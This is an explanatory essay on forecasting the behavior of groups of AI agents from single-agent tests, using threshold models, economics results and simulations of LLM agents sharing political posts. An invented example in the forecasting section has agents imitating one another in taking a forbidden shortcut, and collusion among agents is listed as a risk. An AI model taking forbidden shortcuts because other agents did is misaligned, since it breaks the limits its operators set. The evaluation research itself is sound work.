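# Predicting the behavior of groups of AI agents from tests of single agents

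## What a test of one agent measures, and what it is asked to predict

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, memory or messages, so that it acts over several steps. Developers and safety researchers mostly test agents one at a time, but companies and private users run many of them in places where one agent's actions change what another sees or can do, such as shared code repositories, marketplaces and social media platforms. People still disagree about whether tests of single agents can be used to forecast what a group will do, partly because they dispute the evidence and partly because they use "unpredictable" for two different claims.

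*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, describes a three-step loop in which an agent plans how to make progress on its task, acts with its tools, and observes the outcome before starting again. The model does the planning. The harness, a layer of ordinary software around the model, turns the model's text into actions and feeds the results back as new text. Claude Code, which writes and runs software, is an agent in this sense, and so is OpenClaw, which carries out open-ended errands for consumers.

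Two or more agents form a group when the actions of each affect what the others see or can do. A very large group is a population. Agents can be linked by messages, by structured requests from one program to another, or by a file that both read and write, so a group can exist without anyone having designed it. Reid and colleagues, who consulted companies in mid-2026, found that businesses rarely build systems of deliberately connected agents. The main exception was coding assistants that start several worker agents for parts of a job. But different employees' assistants already work in the same documents, calendars and codebases, and consumers' agents have begun to deal with companies' service agents as customers. There may be no single party able to test the whole of a group like this in advance, which is a large part of why it would be useful to predict the group's behavior from tests of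 its members.

### How a single-agent evaluation works

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the usual parts of an agent test. A task has fixed inputs and a criterion for success. Each attempt is a trial, and the full record of a trial is its transcript. A grader, which can be code, a second language model with a scoring guide, or a person, evaluates either the transcript or the outcome, meaning the state of the environment when the agent stops. The two can differ. For example, a booking agent may finish with the words "Your flight has been booked" when the airline's database holds no reservation.

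For a refund request, the guide outlines several graders used together. One checks the database to see that the ticket is closed and the refund processed. Another checks that the agent verified the customer's identity and paid out no more than 100 dollars, and a language model grades the tone. A language model often plays the customer too, but the tester does not score its conduct. In a single-agent evaluation, one agent acts alone or in scripted surroundings, and the tester scores only what that agent did.

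Because a model's output varies from run to run, testers repeat each task and report the proportion of successes. An agent that succeeds in 150 of 200 trials has an estimated success rate of 0.75, with a standard error of about 0.03. At that rate, its chance of succeeding in all of three attempts is 0.75³, or about 42 percent, and its chance of succeeding in at least one is about 98 percent. Both calculations assume that the trials are independent, meaning that a failure in one doesn't affect the next. This assumption usually doesn't hold inside a group, because one agent's failure can be part of what the next agent reads.

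### What an agent can do and what it tends to do

Evaluations measure capabilities and propensities. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a philosophical definition in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at something if it "tried". *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes a propensity as what a system *tends* to do. For example, being able to write a convincing false message is a capability, while how often an agent sends one when a lie would help it finish a job is a propensity. Most worries about groups concern propensities.

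The two call for different mathematics, as Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out. More capability does not hurt, so the standard model lets the probability of success rise steadily with it:

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the agent's ability, b the difficulty of the task, and a the sharpness of the change from failure to success. With a propensity one can have too little or too much. Their formula therefore multiplies two such curves, one for each edge of an acceptable band from l to u, and rescales the product so that it reaches 1 in the middle of the band:

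P(success) ∝ σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

In one example, an agent chooses between a certain 10 dollars, a 50% chance of 30 dollars, and a 1% chance of 500 dollars. The expected values are 10, 15 and 5 dollars. A reckless agent takes the 1% chance of 500 dollars and an over-cautious agent takes the certain 10 dollars. Only an agent whose risk aversion lies between theirs takes the 50% chance of 30 dollars, which has the highest expected value.

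To test the approach, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues prompted six families of language models to show more or less of four propensities, including risk aversion and a readiness to make claims about things they don't know. Propensities estimated on one set of questions predicted the models' behavior on held-out tasks, and propensity and capability together predicted it better than either did alone. This supports single-agent testing, because it means a measured tendency can carry over to new tasks. But the models answered questions by themselves, so the result doesn't show whether these measurements would also predict behavior in a group of agents.

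They also criticize many propensity tests for reducing an agent's behavior to one summary number, which depends on the mix of situations the test happens to include. This criticism matters more for groups than for anything in their own experiment.

### In a group, the other agents make the context

The complaint is easier to see with a little notation. The response function f(c) is the probability that an agent takes some action in context c, where the context includes whatever the agent is shown about the others. A test score is then an average,

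score = Σ w(c) f(c),

where w(c) is the share of the test made up of context c. In a single-agent evaluation the tester chooses w. In a group, the agents' own actions determine which contexts come up and how often, and the mixture shifts as the group goes on acting. A score can be perfectly accurate for the tester's mixture and still be the wrong number for the group's.

It is also not obvious beforehand which features of the context matter. In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) describe their experiment in which agents browsed a feed of 48 items and chose which to endorse. The agents picked almost exclusively from the top few slots, and visible endorsements from other agents made a difference only among those items. There, having any endorsements raised an item's chances, but having more had no systematic further effect. A test that measured the agents' response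 to endorsement counts without recording position would have missed the main influence on their choices.

### Three ways to forecast a group

In an invented case, ten agents work on a shared job one after another, and each can see whether any earlier agent took a forbidden shortcut. An agent takes the shortcut with probability 0.01 if no earlier agent has, and with probability 0.9 if any has. The task is to predict how many of the ten will take it.

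The simplest forecast averages the members' scores. Tested alone, each agent takes the shortcut in 1 percent of trials, so ten agents should produce 0.1 shortcuts per job. This forecast needs only the scores developers already collect, and it assumes that agents behave the same way in a group as they do alone.

A tester can also compute the group's behavior from the members' measured responses. This takes one more measurement, the 0.9, which the tester can get from a single agent by showing it a record in which another agent has already taken the shortcut. The chance that at least one agent takes the shortcut is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, a little under 10 percent, and once one has, most later agents follow. The expected number of shortcuts is about 0.49 per job, nearly five times the averaged forecast. The shortcuts are also concentrated in a few jobs, with none in about nine jobs out of ten and an average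 of about five in the tenth. For groups too large or complex to compute this way, researchers either simulate them with a surrogate, a statistical model that takes little compute and stands in for the language model, or use mean-field theory, which replaces each agent's particular surroundings with their statistical average.

The remaining option is to run the group itself and watch. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) scores the joint sequence of all the agents' actions and the messages between them, instead of one agent's sequence of actions. Reid and colleagues favor this approach. Their advice is to "test the system, not its components", by assembling the agents as they will be in deployment and letting them interact over many rounds in a controlled environment.

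They acknowledge that the number of possible states grows combinatorially with the number of agents, and that the same starting point can lead to different endings, so a tester has to repeat every run. The agents and the links between them may also change after release, so the group in use may differ from the one tested. In the invented case above, a tester who ran the ten agents five times would have about a 60 percent chance of seeing no shortcut. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) makes it practical to test groups of hundreds by having each model write out a strategy for a game once, instead of querying it every round. But the strategies are fixed, so the model cannot reconsider during the game.

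### Two claims behind the word "unpredictable"

The invented case also shows that group behavior cannot be predicted from single-agent scores alone. Suppose a second model also takes the shortcut in 1 percent of solo trials but ignores what other agents do. A group of ten would average 0.1 shortcuts, compared with 0.49 for the ten agents in the invented case.

The other claim is that group behavior cannot be computed from *any* measurement of a single agent. The example of the ten agents does not support this claim, because two measurements of one agent were enough. Supporting it would require a case in which the tester has measured a single agent's response to everything that affects its choices and the forecast for the group still fails. A practical version, somewhere between the two claims, is that an agent that reads and remembers long messages can face too many different contexts for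 anyone to measure its response to all of them, whether or not that is possible in principle.

Much of the literature is unclear about which claim it makes. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) states that collusion, cascading failures and information leaks among agents "cannot be predicted from single-agent safety evaluations". The weaker reading is that current evaluations cannot predict these behaviors, though better single-agent tests might. The stronger reading is that no evaluation of one agent can, so developers would have to test groups before release or monitor them afterward. The word "emergent" is similarly ambiguous. Here it describes group behavior that the members' separate scores do not show, which leaves open whether better measurements of the members would make it possible to compute that behavior.

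### Who holds what

In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) define an emergent systemic risk as a collective property that arises from the structure and dynamics of interaction, cannot be observed in single-model evaluations, and makes the system as a whole less safe, reliable or accountable. They argue that a system made entirely of well-aligned models can still fail collectively, so safety has to be assessed for the whole network. They present their catalogue of such risks as conceptual and preliminary, with experiments to follow.

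Pierucci and colleagues, who come from the same research group, want to explain population patterns by local interaction rules: who can address whom, what each agent can see, who moves first, and what each one remembers. Their method is to write down a set of rules that might produce a harmful pattern, check in a controlled simulation whether they do, vary the rules to find out which ones matter, and then compare the result with what happens among deployed agents. The program covers only what happens between agents and leaves out the risks that come from one agent and its tools.

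Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, argue that the collective behavior of agents can be predicted from measurements of a single agent, provided that agent is measured in the local context in which it acts. They base this on simulated networks in which agents decide whether to pass on a post. They want such predictions made before deployment, with agent-populated platforms and the swarm-driven cybersecurity incidents of 2026 in mind. Their agents have no memory and see only how many of their contacts have shared the post. For agents with memory or more information, they expect to have to refine the measurement step by step until the predicted group behavior matches the simulated behavior.

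## What economics and sociology found when predicting groups from individuals

Sociologists and economists were trying to predict how groups behave from their members long before language models existed. They could seldom measure directly how one person responds to others, so they relied on models, statistics and a few large experiments. In some cases they studied, a tiny difference between individuals greatly changes what the group does, while in others individuals hardly matter.

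### Thresholds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) studied choices between two actions whose costs and benefits depend on how many others choose each one. His main example is joining a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows. He described each person by a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person does, so someone with a threshold of 0 will riot alone.

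Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, meaning the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody else is willing to join a single rioter, so the riot ends. The average threshold rises only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and one troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds are almost identical.

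The calculation takes one line. If r(t) is the share of the crowd rioting at time t, and F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. In the altered crowd this happens at 1 percent. A forecaster therefore needs the whole distribution of thresholds, and the average can be badly misleading. Granovetter also worked out the case of 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 25. When the standard deviation is just under about 12.2, around six people riot. Just above that value, nearly all of them do.

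Knowing the exact distribution of thresholds in a city is not enough to predict what one crowd will do. Suppose the city's thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 99 percent, and crowds of 100 form at random. About 37 percent of the crowds will contain nobody with a threshold of 0, so nobody riots. About 14 percent more will contain one such person and nobody with a threshold of 1, so only that person riots. Friendships within the crowd also affect the outcome. Granovetter's co-workers simulated crowds in which people gave more weight to friends than to strangers, and a crowd with one person at each threshold from 0 to 99 percent usually produced one rioter instead of 100.

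Granovetter adapted the threshold from the economist Thomas Schelling, who used it in the early 1970s to model residential segregation. In Schelling's best-known version, two kinds of households live on a grid, and a household moves if too few of its neighbors are of its own kind. Suppose each household wants at least a third of its neighbors to be like itself. A board on which the two kinds alternate like chessboard squares satisfies everyone, since a household away from the edge has eight neighbors, counting diagonals, and four are of its own kind. But if a few households leave or arrive at random, some others fall below a third and move, which changes both the neighborhood they leave and the one they enter. The board usually ends up in large clusters of one kind, although no household wanted that much separation. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Schelling's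 main finding about such models was that there may be more than one equilibrium. Here the mixed and segregated boards both satisfy every household, so preferences alone do not determine which one results.

Forecasts like these depend on how well the individuals were measured. Granovetter reports a test by David Dozier, who had records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier used 18 villages to estimate how a woman's characteristics related to her threshold, predicted thresholds for women in the other five, and computed how far adoption would spread. When the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, his forecasts were worse than those from ordinary statistical methods that left thresholds out. Above half, they were far better, and many were close to perfect. Some of the characteristics could not have been measured before adoption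 began, so the good forecasts may overstate the method's accuracy. The poor forecasts still show that a model of interaction built on weak measurements can do worse than a method that ignores interaction.

### The representative individual

Macroeconomists often simplified by treating all the consumers in an economy as one "representative individual", who spends a budget in the way that suits him best and whose choices represent everyone's combined choices. Forecasting a group of AI agents by averaging their solo scores is similar, since the forecaster also studies a single decision-maker and scales up.

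In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu undermined the shortcut of treating an economy as one representative person. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, explains their result for a simple economy where people trade goods they already own. A person's excess demand for each good is the amount he wants at current prices minus the amount he has. Under the textbook assumptions about individuals, this demand is consistent. For instance, a person who chooses one bundle of goods over another never reverses that choice when both are available again. An economy made up of one such person has a single stable equilibrium.

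Adding up many people's excess demands removes most of this structure. Only three properties are sure to remain: the total changes smoothly as prices change, the value of what people want to buy equals the value of what they want to sell, and only relative prices matter. Debreu proved that, leaving aside prices very close to zero, any function with these three properties is the total excess demand of some economy of textbook individuals. An economy can therefore have many equilibria, or unstable ones, even if everyone in it is perfectly rational.

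This result limits what a forecaster can infer from general assumptions. A forecaster who knows only that each person is rational can infer almost nothing about the group. But a forecaster who has measured each person's actual excess demand can still add up the measurements, because the group's excess demand is by definition their sum. Similarly, certifying that each AI agent behaves well provides much weaker evidence about a group than recording how each agent responds to particular situations.

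Kirman had further objections to the representative individual. A policy may affect people differently, so someone who represents the population before a change may not represent it afterward. Even if a representative's choices match the group's total choices, he may prefer one situation when every person he represents prefers another. And when data contradict a representative-individual model, economists cannot tell whether the theory of behavior is wrong or only the assumption that one person can stand for many.

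Kirman and Koch showed in 1986 that the result of Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu still holds when everybody has identical preferences and almost identical incomes, so making people more alike does not solve the problem. Differences between people can make total demand smoother. If each shopper switches abruptly from one good to another at some price, total demand jumps when the shoppers are identical but changes gradually when they switch at different prices. Exact representative agents exist only in narrow cases. In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv find that people's preferences must take a particular linear form for a representative agent to inherit their structure.

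### Responses that change with the rules

Robert Lucas raised a different problem in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists estimated from past data how people had responded to prices, wages or taxes, and used the estimates to forecast the effect of a new policy. Lucas pointed out that those responses depended partly on the policies then in force, because people act on what they expect the government to do. When the policy changes, their expectations and behavior change with it.

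The usual example is inflation and unemployment. In some periods unemployment was lower when inflation was higher, which suggested that a government could increase employment by accepting higher inflation. But once workers and firms expect the higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the extra jobs disappear. The earlier measurements were accurate, but only for people living under the old policy.

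The Lucas critique applies to any forecast that uses a measured response, however precise the measurement. Granovetter had a milder version of this worry. He treated a threshold as belonging to a person in a particular situation, and assumed only that thresholds often stay the same long enough for a crowd to settle.

### A music market with eight histories

People see only one version of history, which makes it hard to know whether a group could have reached a different outcome. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, addressed this problem by running several copies of the same market in parallel. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants could listen to a song, rate it, and download it for free.

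The experimenters randomly assigned about a fifth of the participants to choose independently, seeing only the names of bands and songs. They divided the rest among eight separate "worlds" of about 700 people each, where participants could also see how often earlier members of their own world had downloaded each song. All songs started with zero downloads in every world. They ran the experiment twice, first with the songs in random order, and then with the most downloaded songs at the top of the list in the eight worlds.

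Different songs became popular in different worlds. Salganik and colleagues measured this by calculating how much each song's share of downloads differed, on average, between two worlds. The difference was larger than between two random halves of the people who had chosen independently, and it grew when the list put popular songs first. In all eight worlds, downloads were also more concentrated on a few songs than among people choosing independently.

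The independent group's downloads are comparable to a single-agent evaluation, since they record what people choose when they cannot see each other's choices. These downloads partly predicted which songs would succeed. Better songs did better on average, the best rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for the songs in between. Salganik and colleagues argue that learning more about the songs or the participants could not remove this uncertainty, because similar people choosing from the same songs still produced different outcomes.

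That conclusion is right about predicting which song will win in a particular world. But a forecaster who had also measured how people respond to download counts might have been able to predict how often each song would win. The experiment did not test this. Someone assessing the safety of a group of AI agents may need only the probability of a bad outcome.

The market was also much simpler than a real one. It had few songs, and participants could take part only once and could not discuss the music. The experimenters expected social influence to be stronger outside the experiment. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, inverted the songs' true popularity, and for most songs the false popularity became real over time.

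### A market of random traders

A group can also behave predictably when its members are nothing like what theory assumes. Dan Gode and Shyam Sunder published the best-known case in 1993, and *The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023) describes how they came upon it. They ran a double auction, a market in which buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade takes place when a bid and an ask meet. Each of the six sellers knew only his own costs, and each of the six buyers knew only what a unit was worth to him. Theory predicted a price between 82 and 86 dollars.

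When the traders were mostly business students, prices quickly settled in the low 80s. Sunder then had the students write programs to trade for them. The programs were very different from each other and from the way the students traded by hand, but their prices also ended up in the predicted range, with more fluctuation.

Finally, Gode and Sunder filled the market with 12 copies of a program that chose prices at random, restricted only from proposing a trade at a loss. A seller asked for a random amount between his cost and 200 dollars, and a buyer bid a random amount between zero and the value of the unit to him. The program had no memory, did not learn, and was not designed to maximize profit. The random traders captured around 99 percent of the possible gains from trade, almost the same as the humans. Gode and Sunder suspected a bug and spent months looking for one.

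The auction's rules account for much of this. A buyer who values the good highly draws his bids from a wider range, so he tends to bid more than others, and the auction tends to match him with a low-cost seller. How well this works depends on the other traders in the market. In a simplified version with one worthwhile trade and an unlimited number of traders who ought not to trade, Sunder reports that expected efficiency could fall to about 80 percent.

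Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, dispute the usual conclusion that efficiency comes from the market's rules and hardly depends on the traders. They argue that a market organizer cannot stop buyers from bidding more than a good is worth to them, because he does not know that value. The ban on losses therefore amounts to assuming that the traders are rational in this respect. When Gode and Sunder removed it, the market no longer reached efficient outcomes. Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that prices converged with random traders. In a typical trading period, the standard deviation of prices was 8.53 with random traders, 1.70 with humans, and 1.74 with a program that learned in a simple way from past bids and trades.

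The objection is persuasive, and it makes the result more useful for forecasting. Total gains from trade depended on one modest disposition in every trader and very little else about them, while price stability depended on whether the traders learned. A tester predicting a group therefore has to decide which outcome matters before choosing what to measure in individuals.

### Why a model is easier to measure, and where that ends

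Granovetter thought that thresholds were hard to measure with confidence before people acted. Measuring them is much easier with a language model, because a tester can repeat the same situation as often as necessary without the model remembering earlier attempts. By contrast, a volunteer in a public-goods experiment, where people decide how much to pay into a common pot, remembers the previous rounds. Baumann and Starnini queried their model 200 times for each combination of a post, the number of accounts an agent followed, and the number of those that had shared the post. They could change one of these while holding the others constant.

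People may behave differently in a laboratory than outside it, but a model that receives the same prompt in a test and in a group has the same probability of giving each answer. A tester can also restart a whole group of agents from the same point as often as the budget allows, whereas Salganik and colleagues needed more than 14,000 volunteers to run eight worlds twice.

Copying also makes prediction easier, because one set of measurements describes every copy of a model, whereas Granovetter's forecast needed 100 thresholds. But copies do not even out each other's abrupt changes. If 100 copies all had a threshold of exactly 25, none would join while 24 others were acting, and all would join at 25. Real models are partly random, which softens the jump. Copies in use also have different instructions, tools and histories, somewhat like Kirman and Koch's consumers, who had the same preferences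 but slightly different incomes. This is only an analogy, since their theorem is about demand for goods, but it is a reason not to assume that a group of identical models will behave simply.

The advantage shrinks once agents have memory. An agent that remembers whether each of its last ten encounters went well or badly can have 1,024 different histories in what was previously a single situation. Measuring all of them with 200 queries each takes 204,800 queries instead of 200. Real memories are free text, which has far more possible versions. Baumann and Starnini add that an agent's assigned persona, its incentives and the underlying language model may also affect its response, and they regard anything the measurement leaves out as a potential source of error.

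Lucas's problem takes a different form with language models. A model with fixed parameters does not develop new expectations between runs, so a given prompt produces the same probabilities each time. But a change in a marketplace's rules, or in how its owner monitors it, alters what the agents read and remember, and may put them in situations that nobody measured. A tester who anticipates the change can describe the new situation in a prompt and measure the response beforehand, which economists could rarely do with a whole population.

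An update to the model is harder to anticipate. It can change how every copy responds at once, and the tester then has to repeat the measurements. Baumann and Starnini used an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and keep, so they can reproduce their results on the same version. A company that uses a model through the developer's servers may lose access to the version it tested.

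## Computing a group's behavior from one agent's measured responses

To forecast a group's behavior from one agent, a tester first writes a prompt that describes what the other agents have done, for example that 3 of the 10 accounts the agent follows have shared a post. The tester sends this prompt to the model many times and records how often the agent decides to act. That proportion estimates the response function in one situation. The tester then changes the numbers in the prompt and repeats the measurement for every situation that can come up in the group. The response function turns the share of agents acting now into the share that will act next, so applying it repeatedly shows where the group settles.

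If an agent acts with probability f, an estimate of f from n independent queries has a standard error of √(f(1 − f)/n), which is at most about 0.035 for 200 queries. Halving the standard error takes four times as many queries.

### One solo score, two outcomes

Suppose an agent acts with probability

p(x) = 0.05 + 0.9x²(3 − 2x)

when a share x of the other agents is acting. It acts 5 percent of the time when nobody else does, 19 percent when a quarter of the others do, 50 percent when half do, and 95 percent when all do. A test of the agent on its own gives the 5 percent and nothing else about the curve.

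In a large group where every agent sees all the others, each one sees almost the same share x of agents acting, so the share acting in the next round is close to p(x). If 40 percent of the group acts at the start, about 37 percent act in the next round, then 32, 27 and 21 percent, and the group settles near 6 percent. If 60 percent act at the start, the share rises to 63, 68, 73 and 79 percent, and the group settles near 94 percent.

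The group stops changing when x = p(x), which happens at 0.059, 0.5 and 0.941. The slope of the curve at 0.5 is 1.35, so a group one percentage point above half will be about 1.35 points above it a round later and will keep moving away. This makes 0.5 the tipping point. At 0.059 and 0.941 the slope is 0.3, so a deviation of one point shrinks to 0.3 points. A solo score of 5 percent is compatible with almost nobody in the group acting or almost everybody acting, and a tester needs both the curve and the group's starting point to predict which will happen.

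A group that starts low may not stay low if the curve is slightly higher. Suppose a second agent has the same curve raised by seven points, up to a maximum of 100 percent, so that it acts 12 percent of the time when alone. The low solution no longer exists, so a group that starts with nobody acting drifts up past one half until everybody acts. The two agents differ by 7 points when tested alone and by 94 points in groups that start with nobody acting.

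These are mean-field calculations, which approximate large groups well. But in a group of ten agents, a few that happen to act in the same round can push the others past the tipping point.

### Response curves of real models

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, applied the method to models released in 2023 and 2024. They showed an agent a list of all the other agents with the opinion each one supported, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The opinions were arbitrary letters, so the agent had no reason to prefer either, and it had no memory. Let m be the proportion of the group supporting the first opinion minus the proportion supporting the second. For nine of the ten models, the probability of choosing the first opinion was close to

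P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority.

The share supporting the first opinion is ½(1 + m). The group is at rest when this share equals P(m), which simplifies to m = tanh(βm). If β is 1 or less, the only solution is m = 0, an even split. If β is greater than 1, the even split becomes unstable and two other solutions appear, one favoring each opinion. At β = 1.5, for example, about 93 percent of the group ends up with the same opinion. Physicists use the same equation for a simple model of a magnet, in which each atom tends to line up with the average of all the others.

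In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) report an experiment closer to the invented example. They told an agent how many of its 10 peers had accepted a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston, and asked whether it would accept the claim too. They computed the probability of acceptance from the scores the model assigned to the two possible answers, rather than by repeating the question. Plotted against the number of accepting peers, this probability followed an S-shaped curve whose position depended on the claim and on the peers. For a plausible claim, 3 expert peers were enough to raise the probability to one half, but it took more than 9 unreliable peers.

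Banerjee and Moghaddas then placed 30 agents on a network. For claims in a middle range of plausibility, the belief spread widely in some runs and stayed rare in others, even under identical conditions. In a group this small, a few chance decisions early in the run may determine the outcome. They also measured a second curve, the probability that an agent that already holds the belief will keep it. In another test, they added agents that never gave up the belief. Once the group reached consensus, they removed this pressure, and the other agents kept the belief. Testers therefore need separate curves for adopting and dropping a behavior if their agents can change their minds.

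Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025), in *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, estimated thresholds for agents running on five language models, using choice experiments that earlier researchers had run with people. The agents needed less support from others than people did before backing an energy policy or switching to a new messaging app. Feng and colleagues then simulated the spread of these choices on 18 real networks. When 1 percent of the members, chosen at random, started with the new app, a network with 20 percent GPT-3.5 agents ended up with 2.22 times as many users as a network of people. No language model made decisions during the simulations, so this result is a forecast from measured thresholds and does not show whether real agents on those networks would have done the same.

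Both studies also assume that an agent responds to the *proportion* of its contacts who have acted. Feng and colleagues define the threshold as a share of neighbors. Banerjee and Moghaddas convert every neighborhood into a count out of ten, so an agent with 2 believers among 4 neighbors gets the prompt for 5 out of 10. Baumann and Starnini tested this assumption and found that it was wrong for their model.

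### A thousand agents and four posts

Baumann and Starnini simulated 1,000 agents on three kinds of network. The first two link random pairs of agents, with an average of 2 contacts per agent in the sparse network and 5 in the denser one. The third grows as each new agent links to three existing ones. Most of its agents have 3 to 5 contacts, but a few hubs have many more, up to 155.

All the agents ran on mistral:7b, a small open-weight model. Each agent was prompted to act as a social media user trying to maximize engagement. The prompt included a post and the number of accounts the agent followed that supported it, and asked for a YES or NO on whether to share the post. The four posts called for limiting migration, stopping migration, defunding the police, and a right for everybody to own a gun.

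At the start of each run, a random fraction of the agents had already shared the post. Each other agent decided whether to share it when one of its contacts did, and if it had not yet shared, decided again whenever more of its contacts shared it. An agent could not undo a share, and the run ended after a round with no new sharers. Baumann and Starnini did 100 runs for each post and network at each of up to 12 starting fractions, and the language model made every decision.

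Separately, they measured f(m, k), the chance that an agent answers YES to a single query saying that m of its k contacts have shared the post. They covered 147 values of k between 1 and 155, including every number of contacts that occurred in the networks. With 200 queries for each combination of m and k, this took about two million queries per post.

### From single decisions to a forecast

The measured f(m, k) describes one decision, but an agent that ends a run with three sharing contacts has had three chances: when one contact had shared, when two had, and when three had. The probability that it has shared by then is one minus the probability that it refused every time:

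F_eff(m, k) = 1 − ∏ (1 − f(m′, k)), with the product taken over m′ from 1 to m.

Suppose an agent has three contacts and shares with probability 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 when one, two and three of them have shared. Then F_eff, the probability that the agent has shared by that point, is 0.1 after the first contact shares, 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.64 after the second, and 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.964 after the third. The agent behaves exactly as if it had drawn a random threshold at the start and kept it, so the cascade resembles the one in Granovetter's crowd, except that the distribution of thresholds depends on the number of contacts.

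The simplest way to forecast a cascade is to run the simulation again with a random draw from f(m, k) in place of each query to the language model. The other way is to solve an equation. Since agents on a network see different contacts, x = p(x) is too simple, and Baumann and Starnini used a theory published in 2007 by James Gleeson and Diarmuid Cahalane that follows links instead of agents. Let q be the probability that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent that shares the post. Then

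q = s + (1 − s) Σ eₖ A(k, q).

Here s is the share of agents that start with the post, and eₖ is the proportion of links that lead to an agent with k contacts. Well-connected agents sit at the end of more links, so they get more weight in eₖ than their number alone would give them. A(k, q) is the probability that an agent with k contacts comes to share the post because of its other k − 1 contacts, if each of those shares it with probability q:

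A(k, q) = Σ C(k − 1, m) qᵐ (1 − q)ᵏ⁻¹⁻ᵐ F_eff(m, k),

where the sum runs over m from 0 to k − 1, and C(k − 1, m) is the number of ways to choose m contacts out of k − 1. The equation leaves out the contact at the near end of the link, since the question is whether the far agent can pass the post on to it.

The agent at the far end of a link shares the post either because it was one of the first sharers or because enough of its other contacts shared it. Those contacts are also at the ends of links, so the same q describes them and appears on both sides of the equation, which is why the equation is called self-consistent. To solve it, a forecaster sets q = 0 on the right-hand side, computes a new q, and repeats with each new value until q stops changing. If there are several solutions, this finds the smallest, which is the right one because a cascade grows from its first sharers and stops at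 the first solution it reaches. The final fraction of agents that share the post comes from averaging F_eff over all k contacts of each agent and adding the first sharers.

If every agent had three contacts and the invented probabilities above, and 5 percent of agents started with the post, q would be 0.064 and the final share about 7.3 percent, so the post would hardly spread.

The table gives results for the four real posts. The second column is the measured probability that an agent shares the post when one of its three contacts has shared it. The remaining columns give the computed tipping point, which is the smallest starting fraction of agents sharing the post that leads to at least half sharing it in the end.

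| Post | Shares after 1 of 3 contacts | Tipping point, sparse random | Tipping point, denser random | Tipping point, with hubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit migration | 20% | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| Stop migration | 2% | not reached by 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| Defund the police | 23% | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| Right to own a gun | 82% | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

When the language model made the decisions, the tipping points on the denser random network ranged from 5.9 to 20.6 percent, very close to the computed range. On the network with hubs they ranged from 5.6 to 14.7 percent, a little higher than computed. Baumann and Starnini attribute the deviations near the tipping points to the networks' finite size.

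The gun post behaves differently on the sparse network because a single sharing contact is so often enough to make an agent share it. Each new sharer there brings in an average of 0.79 further sharers on its own, compared with 0.03 to 0.33 for the other posts. If the figure were above 1, the post would spread from almost any start. At 0.79, it reaches 73 percent of the network when about 1.6 percent of agents share it at the start.

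### Why 2 of 10 differs from 20 of 100

An agent that saw 2 of its 10 contacts share a post shared it with probability at most 0.01. When 20 of 100 contacts had shared it, the probability was between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post. The proportion is 20% in both cases, so a response function that depends only on the proportion cannot fit both.

Agents with more contacts became likely to share only after a larger number, but a much smaller percentage, of those contacts had shared. With 20 contacts, sharing became more likely than not when 28 to 34 percent of them had shared, which is six or seven accounts. With 152 contacts, it took 8 to 12 percent, or roughly 12 to 18 accounts. De Marzo and colleagues had already found that a given majority influences most models less as the group gets larger.

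To see how much this matters, Baumann and Starnini averaged the measured curves over all the numbers of contacts that occur in a network and gave every agent the average. On the network with hubs, the final share of sharers differed from the full-response result by 17 to 38 percentage points, averaged over starting shares from 0.5 to 30 percent. For all four posts, the averaged curve made the cascade spread far too easily on this network.

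This happens because hubs dominate the average. Only 11 percent of agents in that network have 10 or more contacts, but they account for most of the distinct contact counts, so they carry 94 percent of the weight. The average curve is therefore close to that of a hub, which needs only a small proportion of its contacts to share, even though most agents are not hubs.

The errors of 17 to 38 points come partly from using a plain average. Across all posts and networks, the mean error was 14 points with the plain average. It fell to 9 points when each number of contacts was weighted by how many agents had that number, and to 7.6 points when it was weighted by how many links led to those agents. But the weighted averages made the forecast worse in three of the twelve cases, and none of the averages brought the error near zero in all twelve.

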